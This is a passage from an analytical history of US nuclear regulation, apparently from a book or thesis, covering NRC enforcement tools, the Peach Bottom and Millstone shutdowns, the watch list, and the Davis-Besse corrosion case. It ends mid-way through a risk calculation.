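The NRC's mildest formal sanction is a notice of violation, which identifies the requirement a utility has broken. If the violation is serious, the agency can add a fine, called a civil penalty. The amount depends on how much the violation matters for safety and on what the utility has already done to correct it. The maximum was $110,000 per violation per day in 1997 and is now $372,240, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), a summary of a federal notice.

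The next step is the confirmatory action letter, in which the NRC writes down what a utility has agreed to do. A utility that breaks the agreement can expect a legally binding order. With an order, the NRC can demand information, shut a reactor, keep it shut, or modify, suspend or revoke the licence. It can also bar individuals from the industry.

The agency uses the lower steps regularly. In 2025 it took 71 "escalated" actions, the category for more serious violations, down from 73 the year before, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These figures include actions against individuals and against companies without a licence. The Commission has also approved more flexibility in setting some fines, as Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) describes.

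Most of these steps begin with a violation, and in its latest enforcement policy the NRC (2026) still presumes that a plant that follows the rules is adequately safe. An INPO finding at a compliant plant therefore gives the agency little to act on.

Lesser measures did not work at Peach Bottom. A 1989 GAO review found that the NRC issued eight notices of violation there between 1970 and 1987, and that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, paid $485,000 in penalties. Taylor recounted that in June 1986 the agency issued a $200,000 penalty for a series of mistakes by licensed operators, which it attributed partly to complacency. That November the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive to express his concern.

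### The Peach Bottom order

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that Peach Bottom's operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 had already stopped for refuelling. The NRC ordered the shutdown because, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, mostly on the night shift, and managers had known or should have known. INPO had warned the chief executive about weak supervision and accountability after its December 1984 evaluation. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade, and it returned twice in 1986. The company responded with two improvement programmes and a reorganisation, but its president admitted to the NRC that these had not changed the attitudes that led to the shutdown. Unit 2 stayed shut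 until May 1989 and Unit 3 until that December. By March 1989 the company had extensively changed its management, from the shift manager up to the chief executive, according to a memorandum on a commissioner's visit filed with Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

INPO's warnings about the plant's management were accurate, but neither its teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors discovered that operators were sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. The strongest sanction in the agency's history thus depended on their tip.

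GAO's count omits five reactors. On 13 March 1979, two weeks before Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee and two reactors at Surry to shut down within 48 hours. The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains why. An engineering firm had used a computer program to calculate earthquake stresses in the plants' pipes. The program let opposing forces cancel out, so the real stresses could have been higher than calculated. Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, thought the danger was low, but the plants did not meet the agency's earthquake rule without a proper analysis. GAO may have been counting only orders about how a company ran its plant, in which case Peach Bottom is the only one.

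The NRC appears to have issued no such shutdown order since Peach Bottom in 1987. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* (2016) that he had found none in the three decades after it. The closest case was Davis-Besse in 2001, where NRC staff drafted a shutdown order and then shelved it. About twenty years after the Peach Bottom operators were caught sleeping, security guards at the plant were caught napping too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* reports that the NRC neither shut the plant nor fined anyone, and that in February 2008 it issued a "White" finding, one of the milder ratings on its colour scale. The two cases did not call for the same penalty, because a sleeping guard is less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator and managers had tolerated the practice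 in 1987. Still, a manager looking at this record would not conclude that the NRC is quick to close plants.

### Permission to restart

The NRC has more power over a reactor that has already stopped, and reactors stop fairly often, partly because they have to refuel. The operating licence also lists the safety equipment that must be working. If something on the list breaks, the utility may have three, seven or thirty days to repair it before it must shut the reactor down. Utilities also choose to shut plants down for safety reasons, usually after "substantial involvement by NRC", according to GAO.

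After an ordinary shutdown, a utility restarts the reactor on its own authority, but the NRC can intervene with a letter or an order and keep the reactor shut until the utility has corrected a list of problems. An earlier GAO review of five plants with chronic safety violations found that the NRC had closed none of them. At four, either an incident made it impossible to keep running or the utility shut the plant once the problems became severe. Lochbaum counted 52 outages of a year or more at US reactors, and the NRC often set out in writing what the owner had to do before restarting. Some of these outages had mainly technical causes, but a nuclear executive is far more likely to have seen a colleague's plant stuck in a long shutdown than to have seen the NRC stop a running one.

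At the Salem plant in New Jersey, failures in several safety systems forced the managers to shut the reactors down. The NRC then listed 43 deficiencies that the company had to address before restarting. All but five had existed while the reactors were running, and two had been problems for six or seven years. The company drew up its own list of about 31,000 jobs to finish before the restart.

Lochbaum found this illogical and asked the NRC whether plants that were too unsafe to restart had been safe in the days before they stopped. The agency replied that they had been, because reactors have several layers of protection and the defects had reduced the margin of safety without creating an undue risk. The utility still had to correct the defects before restarting. Lochbaum has a point, since a faulty pump is no more dangerous the day after a shutdown than the day before. The difference is that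 the NRC's staff must show that a running reactor has become too dangerous before they can stop it, whereas once a reactor is idle and the NRC has intervened, the owner has to satisfy the NRC before restarting it.

The NRC also had a good deal of freedom to decide when a utility had done enough. GAO's 1989 review found that the agency's handling of Peach Bottom's restart appeared reasonable, but that the agency had no general criteria for what a utility must do after a shutdown. The lack of criteria is in one sense unfair to utilities, which cannot know in advance what the NRC will require, but it also gives the NRC more leverage, because a company cannot do only the minimum without knowing what it is.

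In September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked Philadelphia Electric's executives and told them that the plant would not run again anytime soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The commissioners kept some leverage when they finally voted 3–0 to lift the order. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the company still had to complete a list of technical items, with inspectors watching, before the plant could reach full power.

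Withholding permission to restart a plant works only if the NRC waits until the problems are fixed. Cooper, a plant in Nebraska, was shut for nine months in 1994 and 1995 over failures in its safety systems. NRC inspectors told GAO that the agency relied on the company's plans, promises and monitoring of its own progress when it let the plant restart. The plant improved for several months and then quickly got worse. An NRC audit later found that managers had not corrected many of the problems they had promised to fix.

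### What each sanction costs

The NRC estimated that a shutdown cost a utility between $249,000 and $310,000 a day in operating costs and replacement electricity, according to GAO's 1997 report. That is $91 million to $113 million a year. In fiscal 1996 the agency fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million.

| Sanction, in 1997 figures | Cost to the utility | Equivalent days of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
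| Average fine for a plant that received one | $132,000 | About half a day |
| Salem's fines, the highest of any plant | $600,000 | About 2 |
| All fines on all 28 plants | $3.7 million | 12 to 15 |
| One plant shut for a year | $91–113 million | 365 |

The same was true of the plant the NRC punished most severely. In 1988 the agency proposed fining Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, then the largest penalty in the agency's history, and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. The company's fine equalled four or five days of shutdown at the 1997 rates. Unit 2 alone was idle for nearly 26 months after the order, which would have cost $195 million to $243 million at those rates.

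A utility might have to decide whether to spend $12 million to fix a problem found by INPO. Even if ignoring the problem were certain to bring an average fine, the fine would equal about 1% of the repair cost. But by these numbers, if ignoring it raised the chance of a year-long shutdown by 11 to 13 percentage points, the repair would be worth paying for. The threat of a shutdown can therefore justify the repair even if the utility thinks one is unlikely, as long as it thinks the neglected problem could plausibly lead to one.

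The daily figure overstates the penalty for a utility that could pass the cost of replacement electricity on to its customers. GAO noted that safety problems burden customers as well as owners. The figure understates the penalty in other cases because it leaves out the cost of the repairs the NRC wants, which can be larger.

### When the NRC declines to act

Any member of the public may petition the NRC to use these powers against a plant, but nobody outside the agency can normally make it do so. In July 1986 the Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group petitioned it over Pilgrim, a reactor near Plymouth that Boston Edison had closed that April. The group asked the NRC to order the company to show why the plant should not stay closed, or have its licence suspended, until the company had dealt with poor management, inadequate emergency plans and a weak containment structure.

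The NRC refused to issue the order on the emergency plans and the containment, and put off a decision on management. But it agreed to keep Pilgrim shut until it was satisfied with the management and the emergency plans. The group challenged the refusal in court and lost when the First Circuit held in *Massachusetts Pub. Interest Rsch. Grp., Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1988) that judges could not review it.

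The court relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case in which prisoners facing execution wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court ruled that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency knows best how to spend its limited resources, that it generally does not coerce anyone by declining to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. The presumption gives way if Congress, or perhaps the agency's own rules, has set a standard that judges can apply.

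The First Circuit found no such standard. The Atomic Energy Act provides that the NRC "may" revoke a licence, and the NRC's regulations let its officials start proceedings "as appropriate". The petitioners' best evidence was a 1975 ruling in which the agency said an order "would have been required" if a petition raised substantial safety issues. The judges read the whole ruling and concluded that it left the decision to the official in charge. Other appeals courts have since reached the same result, including the Seventh Circuit in 1989 and the Second Circuit in 2004.

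Public Citizen won its case over training rules because Congress had ordered the NRC to establish requirements. Congress authorized the NRC to take enforcement action but did not require it to. The First Circuit left open one exception, for an agency that in effect abandons its legal duty to protect the public, but a plant's critics would find that very hard to prove.

The law also lets a utility demand a hearing and then appeal to a court if the NRC moves to suspend or revoke its licence, but the plant's neighbours can usually do neither if the NRC does nothing. This gives officials one more reason to leave a reactor running in a doubtful case, and a utility can judge how serious the threat is only by the agency's willingness to carry it out.

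### Too drastic to be believed

Revoking a licence, or closing a running plant for a long time, is so drastic that a manager may reasonably doubt the NRC would do it. In 1997 six states got more than half their electricity from nuclear power. When the NRC closed the five reactors in 1979, the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979) warned that customers would probably pay more for electricity. GAO's earlier review found that the commissioners could not agree on which safety problems would justify closing a plant, and inspectors later told GAO that they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right that persuasion works because the regulator can escalate, persuasion should stop working when the regulator is unwilling to use its most severe sanctions.

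Delaying a reactor's restart is a sufficient sanction, so the NRC does not need to revoke the licence. The agency can keep a reactor shut for two weeks or two years, depending on how bad the problems are, which gives it options between a small fine and ruining the operator. It can do this without declaring that the plant was dangerous. Delay also takes little resolve, because a reactor under a restart order stays idle until the NRC agrees to let it run. The agency's hesitation makes revocation hard to believe, but it also keeps a stopped plant stopped, so the threat of delay is believable.

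This reply is mostly right, but it does not cover the time when the plant is still running. GAO thought holding plants shut was an effective way to get old problems fixed, but it sometimes came long after a plant had begun to decline. A manager who expects to avoid a serious breakdown for a few years can put off repairs for that long. The prospect of a difficult restart may even give him a reason to keep running a troubled reactor that he should shut down.

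Delay was also slow to influence the people at Peach Bottom. After the commissioners rebuked the company in September 1987, its chief operating officer told an industry adviser that their reaction was about what he had expected and just one of the necessary hurdles. In October, at the end of an INPO visit, the chief executive asked the team why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. Both accounts come from a letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent to the company's board in January 1988, so they give only one side of the dispute.

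In that letter Pate told the directors that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for it. He asked the company to show the letter to the utilities' insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Days earlier Austin had assured the NRC that the company was addressing INPO's findings, including Pate's recommendations, in its plans for restarting the plant.

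INPO had been making many of the same criticisms to the same executives since 1984, while the plant was running and earning money. By 1988 the company was paying for two idle reactors and needed the NRC's consent to start either of them. The scandal over the sleeping operators also put pressure on the board, so the shutdown alone did not cause the resignation. But INPO had gained no power in the meantime, and its advice was now part of what the company offered the NRC in order to restart the reactors.

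## The watch list and the Millstone shutdowns

INPO's advice had influence at Peach Bottom once the NRC had shut the plant. Millstone, a three-reactor station near New London, Connecticut, is a test of what INPO could do while the NRC let a declining plant run. The NRC knew for years that Millstone was getting worse. It fined the owner, Northeast Utilities, but did not order the reactors to stop, and until January 1996 it left them off the watch list, its public list of plants in decline. INPO therefore had several years to try to turn Millstone around without much help from the regulator.

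### How the watch list worked

After the equipment failures at Davis-Besse in June 1985, the NRC decided that its senior managers should meet regularly to discuss the plants that worried them most. From 1986 they met about every six months, with a notebook of inspection results, violations and performance indicators for those plants. The indicators were mostly counts, such as how often a plant's safety systems had failed. If a plant was slipping, the managers could send the utility a "trending letter" as a warning. If it was in worse shape, they could put it on the watch list.

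The list had three categories. McCree (1997), in *Summary of the NRC Senior Management Meeting*, gave the results of the twenty-second meeting, held that January:

| Category | Meaning | Plants in January 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant has improved and leaves the list | None |
| 2 | The plant may run, but the NRC watches it closely | Crystal River 3, Dresden 2 and 3, Indian Point 3, LaSalle 1 and 2, Maine Yankee, Salem 1 and 2, Zion 1 and 2 |
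| 3 | The plant is shut and needs the NRC's permission to restart | Millstone 1, 2 and 3 |

A listing brought more inspections, official letters and a good deal of unwelcome publicity, but it carried no fine and did not by itself change the utility's legal duties. The list was public, unlike INPO's grades, and it was a targeted threat because it named particular plants.

Commonwealth Edison ran six nuclear stations in Illinois, and one of them, Dresden, was already on the watch list in 1996. In the second half of that year the company committed about $200 million more to fixing its nuclear problems and changed its senior management. It also had a team from INPO and other utilities examine LaSalle and Zion, which the NRC had not yet listed. The team blamed poor leadership and a lack of teamwork and accountability, which matched what NRC inspectors had observed. In January 1997 the NRC listed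 both plants, and its managers decided to ask the chief executive for evidence that the company could run six stations at once. INPO's people were useful, but the company they were working for was already under NRC scrutiny.

### Millstone's decline

According to GAO, an independent auditor who reviewed Millstone in 1996 traced its troubles to the late 1980s, when managers who expected competition in the electricity market decided to cut costs and operate close to the regulatory minimum. They postponed maintenance and let the backlog of uncorrected problems grow. The strategy was profitable for some time. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, describe a ten-year period before the shutdown when operating failures became more serious and the NRC took more action, while the company's earnings, share price and executive pay generally rose.

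The NRC's senior managers first discussed Millstone as a candidate for the watch list in 1991, and the agency later acknowledged that the plant had been declining for years before that. In May 1992 it formed a special panel to coordinate its work there, according to an NRC index of Millstone documents. But it did not put the plant on the watch list, largely because the company kept announcing improvements. The NRC's inspector general found that Millstone's managers would identify a problem and draw up a "grandiose" plan to fix it. The NRC would then take a year or two to find out whether the plan had worked. Some things improved for a while, and that was enough to delay stronger action.

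In May 1993 workers found a leak in a high-pressure steam line. A proper repair meant shutting the reactor down, so they tried about 30 times over 74 days to stop the leak while the reactor was running. Their attempts eventually made the leak worse and forced a shutdown. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant had recommended shutting the reactor down, but his regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for it. A former head of the NRC's staff told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown if he had known.

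The NRC later called the event "egregious" and fined the company $237,500, which was less than the agency's own estimate of the cost of a one-day shutdown. A manager comparing the two figures would have concluded that the company had come out ahead financially by keeping the reactor running for 74 days, even though the NRC thought workers had faced an unacceptable risk.

Workers who raised problems could face retaliation. NRC investigators concluded that managers at Unit 1 had harassed an engineer who found that an emergency cooling system could not work, to try to influence his evaluation, and had then passed him over for a job. Northeast Utilities' *NU Response to Alleged Violation of 10 C.F.R. § 50.7* (1994) is the company's formal reply to that finding. According to an NRC letter, the agency fined the company when it found discrimination of this kind. In December 1995, the NRC set up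 a group of senior officials to review how Millstone employees' complaints had been handled.

Millstone's staff had more reason to fear their own managers than the public, so INPO's confidentiality would have done little to make them candid. The visiting INPO team may have learned less from them than it would have from staff at a better-run plant.

The most damaging problem was that Millstone was operating outside its approved design. Each plant has a safety analysis report that describes how the plant and its safety systems should work, and the NRC presumes that a plant is safe if it follows its report. During refuelling, workers at Unit 1 regularly moved all the fuel from the reactor into its storage pool, although the report described a different procedure as normal. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut in November 1995 that the agency's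 regional staff had known about the practice but said they had not known it conflicted with the report. Jackson later said that the NRC had stopped inspecting plants against their designs too early.

Public Citizen's *Regulations Violated at Nuclear Reactors Across Country* points out that Northeast Utilities did not discover the design problems itself; they came to light through NRC inspections prompted by events at the plant or whistleblowers' allegations. The Day's *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems* argues that the NRC documented the problems but was slow to see that together they were serious, and acted forcefully only when press and political pressure grew. The Day is the local newspaper and is partly praising its own reporting, but GAO and the inspector general described much the same delay.

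### The shutdowns and the recovery

Northeast Utilities shut Unit 1 on 4 November 1995. According to an NRC chronology (1998), the agency wrote to the company on 13 December and required it to report, before restarting the reactor, how it would comply with its licence and its safety analysis report. In January 1996 the NRC put all three units on the watch list in Category 2, while Units 2 and 3 were still running. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company shut Unit 2 in February over screens in the containment sump, which keep debris out of the emergency cooling water, and Unit 3 in March over a valve that helps to seal the containment building.

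In June the NRC moved the units to Category 3, and after that the commissioners themselves had to approve each restart. At a public meeting, Jackson acknowledged that the agency now believed it had been late in first listing them (NRC, 1997).

In September 1996, Northeast Utilities hired Bruce Kenyon from a South Carolina utility to run its nuclear business. He told the commissioners at the same meeting that the main cause was poor leadership. He said the company had "defaulted to regulatory minimums" and stopped comparing itself with other utilities, and that when he arrived it was "as close to a dysfunctional organization as I have ever encountered".

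Kenyon replaced the top managers with two people hired from outside and four on loan from other companies. PECO, formerly Philadelphia Electric, the operator of Peach Bottom, had agreed to provide the team for Unit 1 for at least two years, and Virginia Power made the same commitment for Unit 2. About 100 Millstone employees had visited other plants to see how they worked. A committee of the company's trustees met twice a month to follow the recovery. Kenyon called his budget "almost embarrassing". GAO put the cost of the repairs at several hundred million dollars, and the company also had to pay for three idle reactors.

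The NRC had relied on the plant owner's word at Cooper, but it did not do so at Millstone. Two engineering firms, Sargent & Lundy and Parsons, independently checked whether the repairs had brought the plant back into line with its design. A third firm, Little Harbor Consultants, looked at whether employees could raise safety concerns. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC), which blamed the crisis on senior managers' cost-cutting, monitored the contractors' independence and helped choose some of the systems they checked. Sargent & Lundy found a great many faults at Unit 3, most of them minor. It had examined four of the plant's 88 systems, along with 11 that connect to them, and NEAC doubted that the plant's owner had done adequate work on the systems nobody had checked.

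Unit 3 resumed producing power in July 1998. The NRC's agenda for one of the commissioners' meetings before the restart, when the reactor had been shut for about 26 months, included the checking firm, public officials and citizens' groups as well as the company. The NRC (1999) judged Unit 3's safety performance acceptable the following April. Unit 2 was still shut then, more than three years after it stopped, and restarted later. Unit 1 never ran again. The company chose to decommission it on economic grounds, although Public Citizen counts the design problems among the causes.

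### What INPO knew

The best public evidence of INPO's view of Millstone comes from its October 1992 evaluation, which Public Citizen obtained. In December 1993, Lieberman quoted parts of it in a letter to Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman. The NRC later released the letter with Selin's reply.

INPO had found a senior control room operator reading a newspaper while the reactor was changing operating modes. On another occasion, an employee from outside the operations department walked into the control room, got permission to use the plant computer and looked up a restaurant menu. INPO told Unit 3's managers to make the control room more formal. In its public rating of the same period, the NRC called the professionalism of Unit 3's operators "very good".

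The second discrepancy Lieberman found concerned liquid radioactive waste. INPO wrote that the amount and radioactivity of the waste Millstone discharged had been among the highest in the industry for six years. The NRC called the plant's controls "highly effective" and said the programme exceeded the agency's requirements. Both could be right about the waste, because a plant can stay well within the legal limits and still discharge more than almost any other. The two accounts of the control room are harder to reconcile. Selin replied that NRC staff would check each major INPO finding against the agency's own reports.

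Millstone was not unusual in this respect. The Los Angeles Times reported that, by Public Citizen's count, INPO criticised operator training and qualification 35 times in its evaluations across the country, and the NRC addressed only 13 of these problems.

INPO thus saw low standards at Millstone three years before Unit 1 shut, and in at least two areas it judged the plant more harshly than the NRC did. We have only a few passages from one evaluation, so we don't know the plant's grade, whether INPO had noticed the growing backlog, the harassment or the refuelling procedure, how the managers responded, or whether INPO's chief executive took the matter to the company's board. INPO keeps such records confidential, and the NRC's files are of limited help because its inspectors had to read each evaluation but were forbidden to list its findings or ask the utility for the grade. They could record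 only whether INPO's assessment broadly agreed with the NRC's and describe any significant difference in general terms.

Because the record is closed, outsiders cannot tell which of two things happened. INPO may have warned Northeast Utilities forcefully and been ignored, as it was by the executives responsible for Peach Bottom, in which case it needed a stronger penalty to back up its warnings. Or it may have reported some untidy habits and missed how badly the plant was run, in which case it needed better inspections. Outsiders can tell what happened at Peach Bottom partly because Pate's letter to the directors became public.

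The public record supports a narrower conclusion. INPO's evaluations, the annual ranking in front of other chief executives and the shared insurer were all in place in October 1992, but Millstone continued to decline for another three years. The NRC's ratings may have made this worse, because an executive who did not want to spend money could point to a public assessment that was more favourable than INPO's private one.

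### The plants the NRC was slow to list

GAO's 1997 review suggests that Millstone was an extreme case of a common problem. The 14 plants on the list that year were the most since 1988. Over 11 years the NRC had listed 41 plants, or 37% of the country's total, and 24 of them had stayed on the list for two years or more. The agency knew that about half of the listed plants were poor performers long before it listed them. The NRC told GAO that it had discussed 43 other plants without listing them. Some of those may have recovered after a warning from INPO or the NRC, but the number alone does not show how many.

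GAO gave several reasons for the delay. The NRC trusted plants' backup systems and relied heavily on managers' promises. It also did not assess managers. Its inspection guidance had once included this, but the agency removed it in the early 1990s, and officials told GAO that competent management was the utility's responsibility and that the NRC lacked the skills to judge it. INPO does judge leadership, so this was where the NRC could have learned the most from INPO. GAO wanted the NRC to assess managers itself and to set out in advance which sanctions would follow if a utility failed to fix a problem in time. The agency agreed with the "basic thrust" of this but defended its decision to let the plants run.

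The commissioners also had doubts, and in 1996 the NRC hired the consulting firm Arthur Andersen to study how its managers chose plants for the list. As the staff explained in the NRC's *Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators* (1997), the consultants read the records of the meetings from 1992 to 1996 and interviewed more than 30 people, including five utility executives. They also built a model that applied fixed criteria to nine indicators for 109 plants.

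Arthur Andersen concluded that the plants on the list belonged there, but that the NRC had sometimes been slow and had treated plants with apparently similar performance differently. According to GAO, the firm identified ten unlisted plants whose indicators resembled those of listed ones. Those ten did not necessarily have problems as serious as Millstone's. The consultants presented their criteria as an illustration and warned the NRC to rely on the method rather than the numbers. As the staff admitted to the commissioners, there was no independent standard for deciding which plants should have been on the list.

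Utilities objected that the list was subjective, and Arthur Andersen's study largely supported them. It called the process highly subjective, with unclear criteria and some managers unsure of their own role. Utilities could not tell in advance what would get a plant listed or removed. This was unfair to them, and it also made the threat less effective, because their managers could more easily persuade themselves that it wouldn't apply to them.

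However, the consultants mostly found errors that favoured the utilities, and their interviews produced no agreement that any listed plant should have been left off the list. Judgement also sometimes identified plants that the indicators did not. The NRC listed Crystal River 3 and LaSalle in January 1997 although their indicators were unremarkable, and Arthur Andersen found two listed plants that the indicators alone would not have picked out.

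In November 1986 INPO wrote to the NRC's chairman, urging the agency not to adopt its own indicators for formal regulatory use and to rely instead on data the industry had developed. The NRC went ahead, but it dropped an indicator of overdue maintenance because the industry objected. That indicator might have alerted the NRC to Millstone's decline sooner, since the plant's maintenance backlog was one of the clearest signs of it. The remaining indicators came largely from the utilities' own reports, which the agency made no concerted effort to verify. At the end of the 1990s the NRC replaced the watch list with colour-coded ratings based on estimated risk.

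### INPO's pressure without the regulator's

Millstone is good evidence that industry pressure was not always enough. It also fits the prediction that if the NRC paid little attention, most plants would carry on as before while problems built up at a few. GAO found almost exactly this pattern in the NRC's figures. The industry as a whole was improving, but several plants chronically performed poorly. This is only modest support, because some plants may have been harder to run well for other reasons, such as age or design. The evidence also comes from plants that the NRC chose to list or GAO chose to study. If INPO persuaded a failing utility to reform before the regulator noticed, the public would probably never have heard of it.

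We can't separate the effect of the watch list on Northeast Utilities from the effects of the shutdowns and other pressures. The company changed its managers, budget and habits within about a year of the first listing, which is the case for crediting the regulator. But Unit 1 had already been shut for two months when the listing came, and all three reactors were idle by the time Kenyon arrived. The company also faced whistleblowers, hostile newspapers and a possible criminal prosecution, which the NRC was discussing with the US Attorney.

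Judging by the plants that kept running, publicity alone seems to have done less than a shutdown. The NRC first listed Dresden in June 1987, took it off in December 1988 and put it back in January 1992. Five years later NRC managers still described the improvement there as slow and uneven. LaSalle improved after a trending letter in 1994, so the NRC told the company in January 1995 that the decline had stopped, but within two years the plant was on the list. Millstone was in the more serious Category 3, which kept its reactors shut.

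Other utilities also had good reason to want Millstone fixed. After the NRC discovered how far the plant had strayed from its approved design, it lost confidence in the rest of the industry and required the owners of all 110 reactors to certify that theirs complied. One company's neglect had made extra work for every utility, and that kind of shared risk should make peers intervene. The other utilities did eventually provide the managers, procedures and working examples that Millstone needed, which the NRC could not have supplied itself. But they did so only after Northeast Utilities had shut its reactors and needed federal permission to restart them.

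## Risk-informed oversight and the Davis-Besse corrosion

In April 2000 the NRC replaced the plant ratings and watch list that had been slow to catch the problems at Millstone. The new Reactor Oversight Process directs inspections and penalties according to the estimated risk of an accident. The industry had wanted a less intrusive regulator, and in some ways the NRC became one. If INPO's influence depends on the NRC, this change could have weakened INPO. Two years later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

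### Why the NRC changed its system

Under the old system, the NRC gave each plant an overall assessment every 12 to 24 months. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a review of the new process, the industry and others complained that the agency's regions applied the ratings inconsistently and that the NRC had no clear response to the problems it identified.

INPO joined in the complaints. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reported its claim that NRC officials, particularly in the regions, were intruding on the responsibilities of plant managers. INPO accepted that the NRC could regulate the industry and put pressure on a utility whose plant performed badly, but it objected to officials telling the utility how to improve. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, asked the agency's inspector general to look into the allegations.

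In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee handled the NRC's budget, threatened deep cuts unless the agency reformed. Critics who thought the NRC too lenient also had reason to want clearer rules, because vague criteria had let the agency leave plants like Millstone off its watch list for years. The NRC held public meetings with industry representatives, state agencies and the Union of Concerned Scientists, and tested the new process at several sites for six months in 1999.

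The commissioners had also considered assessing plant managers directly. In 1998 they chose instead to infer the quality of management from a plant's performance, and they stopped funding a method for judging it, as GAO reported in 2004. This was close to what INPO had asked for. It also meant that INPO was the body most likely to notice if a plant's managers were getting worse while its equipment still worked.

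### How a finding gets its colour

The new process starts with baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its performance. In fiscal year 2005, NRC inspectors spent an average of 77 hours a week at each plant, nearly three-quarters of that time on baseline inspections. They cannot look at everything, so they choose what to check partly by how much it matters to the risk of an accident.

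When inspectors find a deficiency they consider more than minor, the NRC estimates how much it raised the risk and gives it a colour. For most equipment faults, the measure is the increase in the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. A finding is green if the increase is below 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000 and red above that. Expert panels set the thresholds for matters that do not fit this measure, such as emergency planning.

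Suppose inspectors discover that a backup pump has been broken for three months, and that the plant's yearly probability of core damage is 2 in 100,000 higher while the pump is out of service. Over a quarter of a year, the fault added 5 in a million to the probability of core damage, so the finding is white. If the utility had repaired the pump within two weeks, the fault would have added less than 1 in a million, and the finding would have been green.

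The NRC combines these findings with statistics that the utilities report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and places each plant in one of five oversight categories. After one or two white results, inspectors usually return to check that the utility has found and corrected the cause. Worse results lead to an independent investigation of how far the problem extends. If a plant is in the worst category that still allows it to run, a team may spend several months deciding whether it should keep running.

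From 2001 to 2005 the NRC made more than 4,000 findings, about 97% of them green. Of the other 98, 86 were white and 12 were yellow or red. Even so, 79 of the 103 reactors received extra oversight at some point, and five received the highest level.

This addressed one of the main complaints about the watch list, because utilities could now see in advance what would bring more inspections, but they could also see what would not. A utility has to correct a green finding, but the finding does not move the plant into a higher category. Many of INPO's concerns, such as weak supervision or a growing backlog of small repairs, would be green if the NRC recorded them at all. Managers who might once have corrected such problems because they could not predict how the regulator would respond now had less reason to do so.

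### The bulletin and the shutdown order

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor on Lake Erie, owned at the time by FirstEnergy. A steel lid more than six inches thick closes the top of its reactor vessel, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid so that control rods can move in and out of the core. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and quickly turns to steam, it leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but acid that stays wet can corrode ordinary steel at up to four inches a year.

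In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can separate a nozzle from the lid and let cooling water escape from the reactor. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. Only Davis-Besse and one reactor at the D.C. Cook plant did not plan to meet the deadline. FirstEnergy proposed to inspect Davis-Besse in April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown already scheduled for the end of March.

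The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through this part of the reactor and required a shutdown within 36 hours of a confirmed leak. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof before they could order a shutdown, and they could not get that proof while the plant was running.

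The staff drafted an order anyway, on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so they used the guidance for requests to change a licence. That guidance sets five tests: whether the plant meets the inspection rules, keeps enough layers of protection, keeps enough safety margin, adds little to the risk of core damage, and monitors the parts in question. In mid-September 2001 the staff concluded that Davis-Besse passed only the first test, and later decided it probably failed that one too.

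At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor by 16 February, lower its operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk, but later learned that FirstEnergy planned to assign someone who already had other duties. Within days of the offer, the NRC accepted it and dropped the order.

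### The risk estimate

The NRC's estimate of the risk had two parts. It put the yearly probability that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50. It then took FirstEnergy's figure of about 1 in 370 for the probability that such a loss would damage the core. Together these give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054

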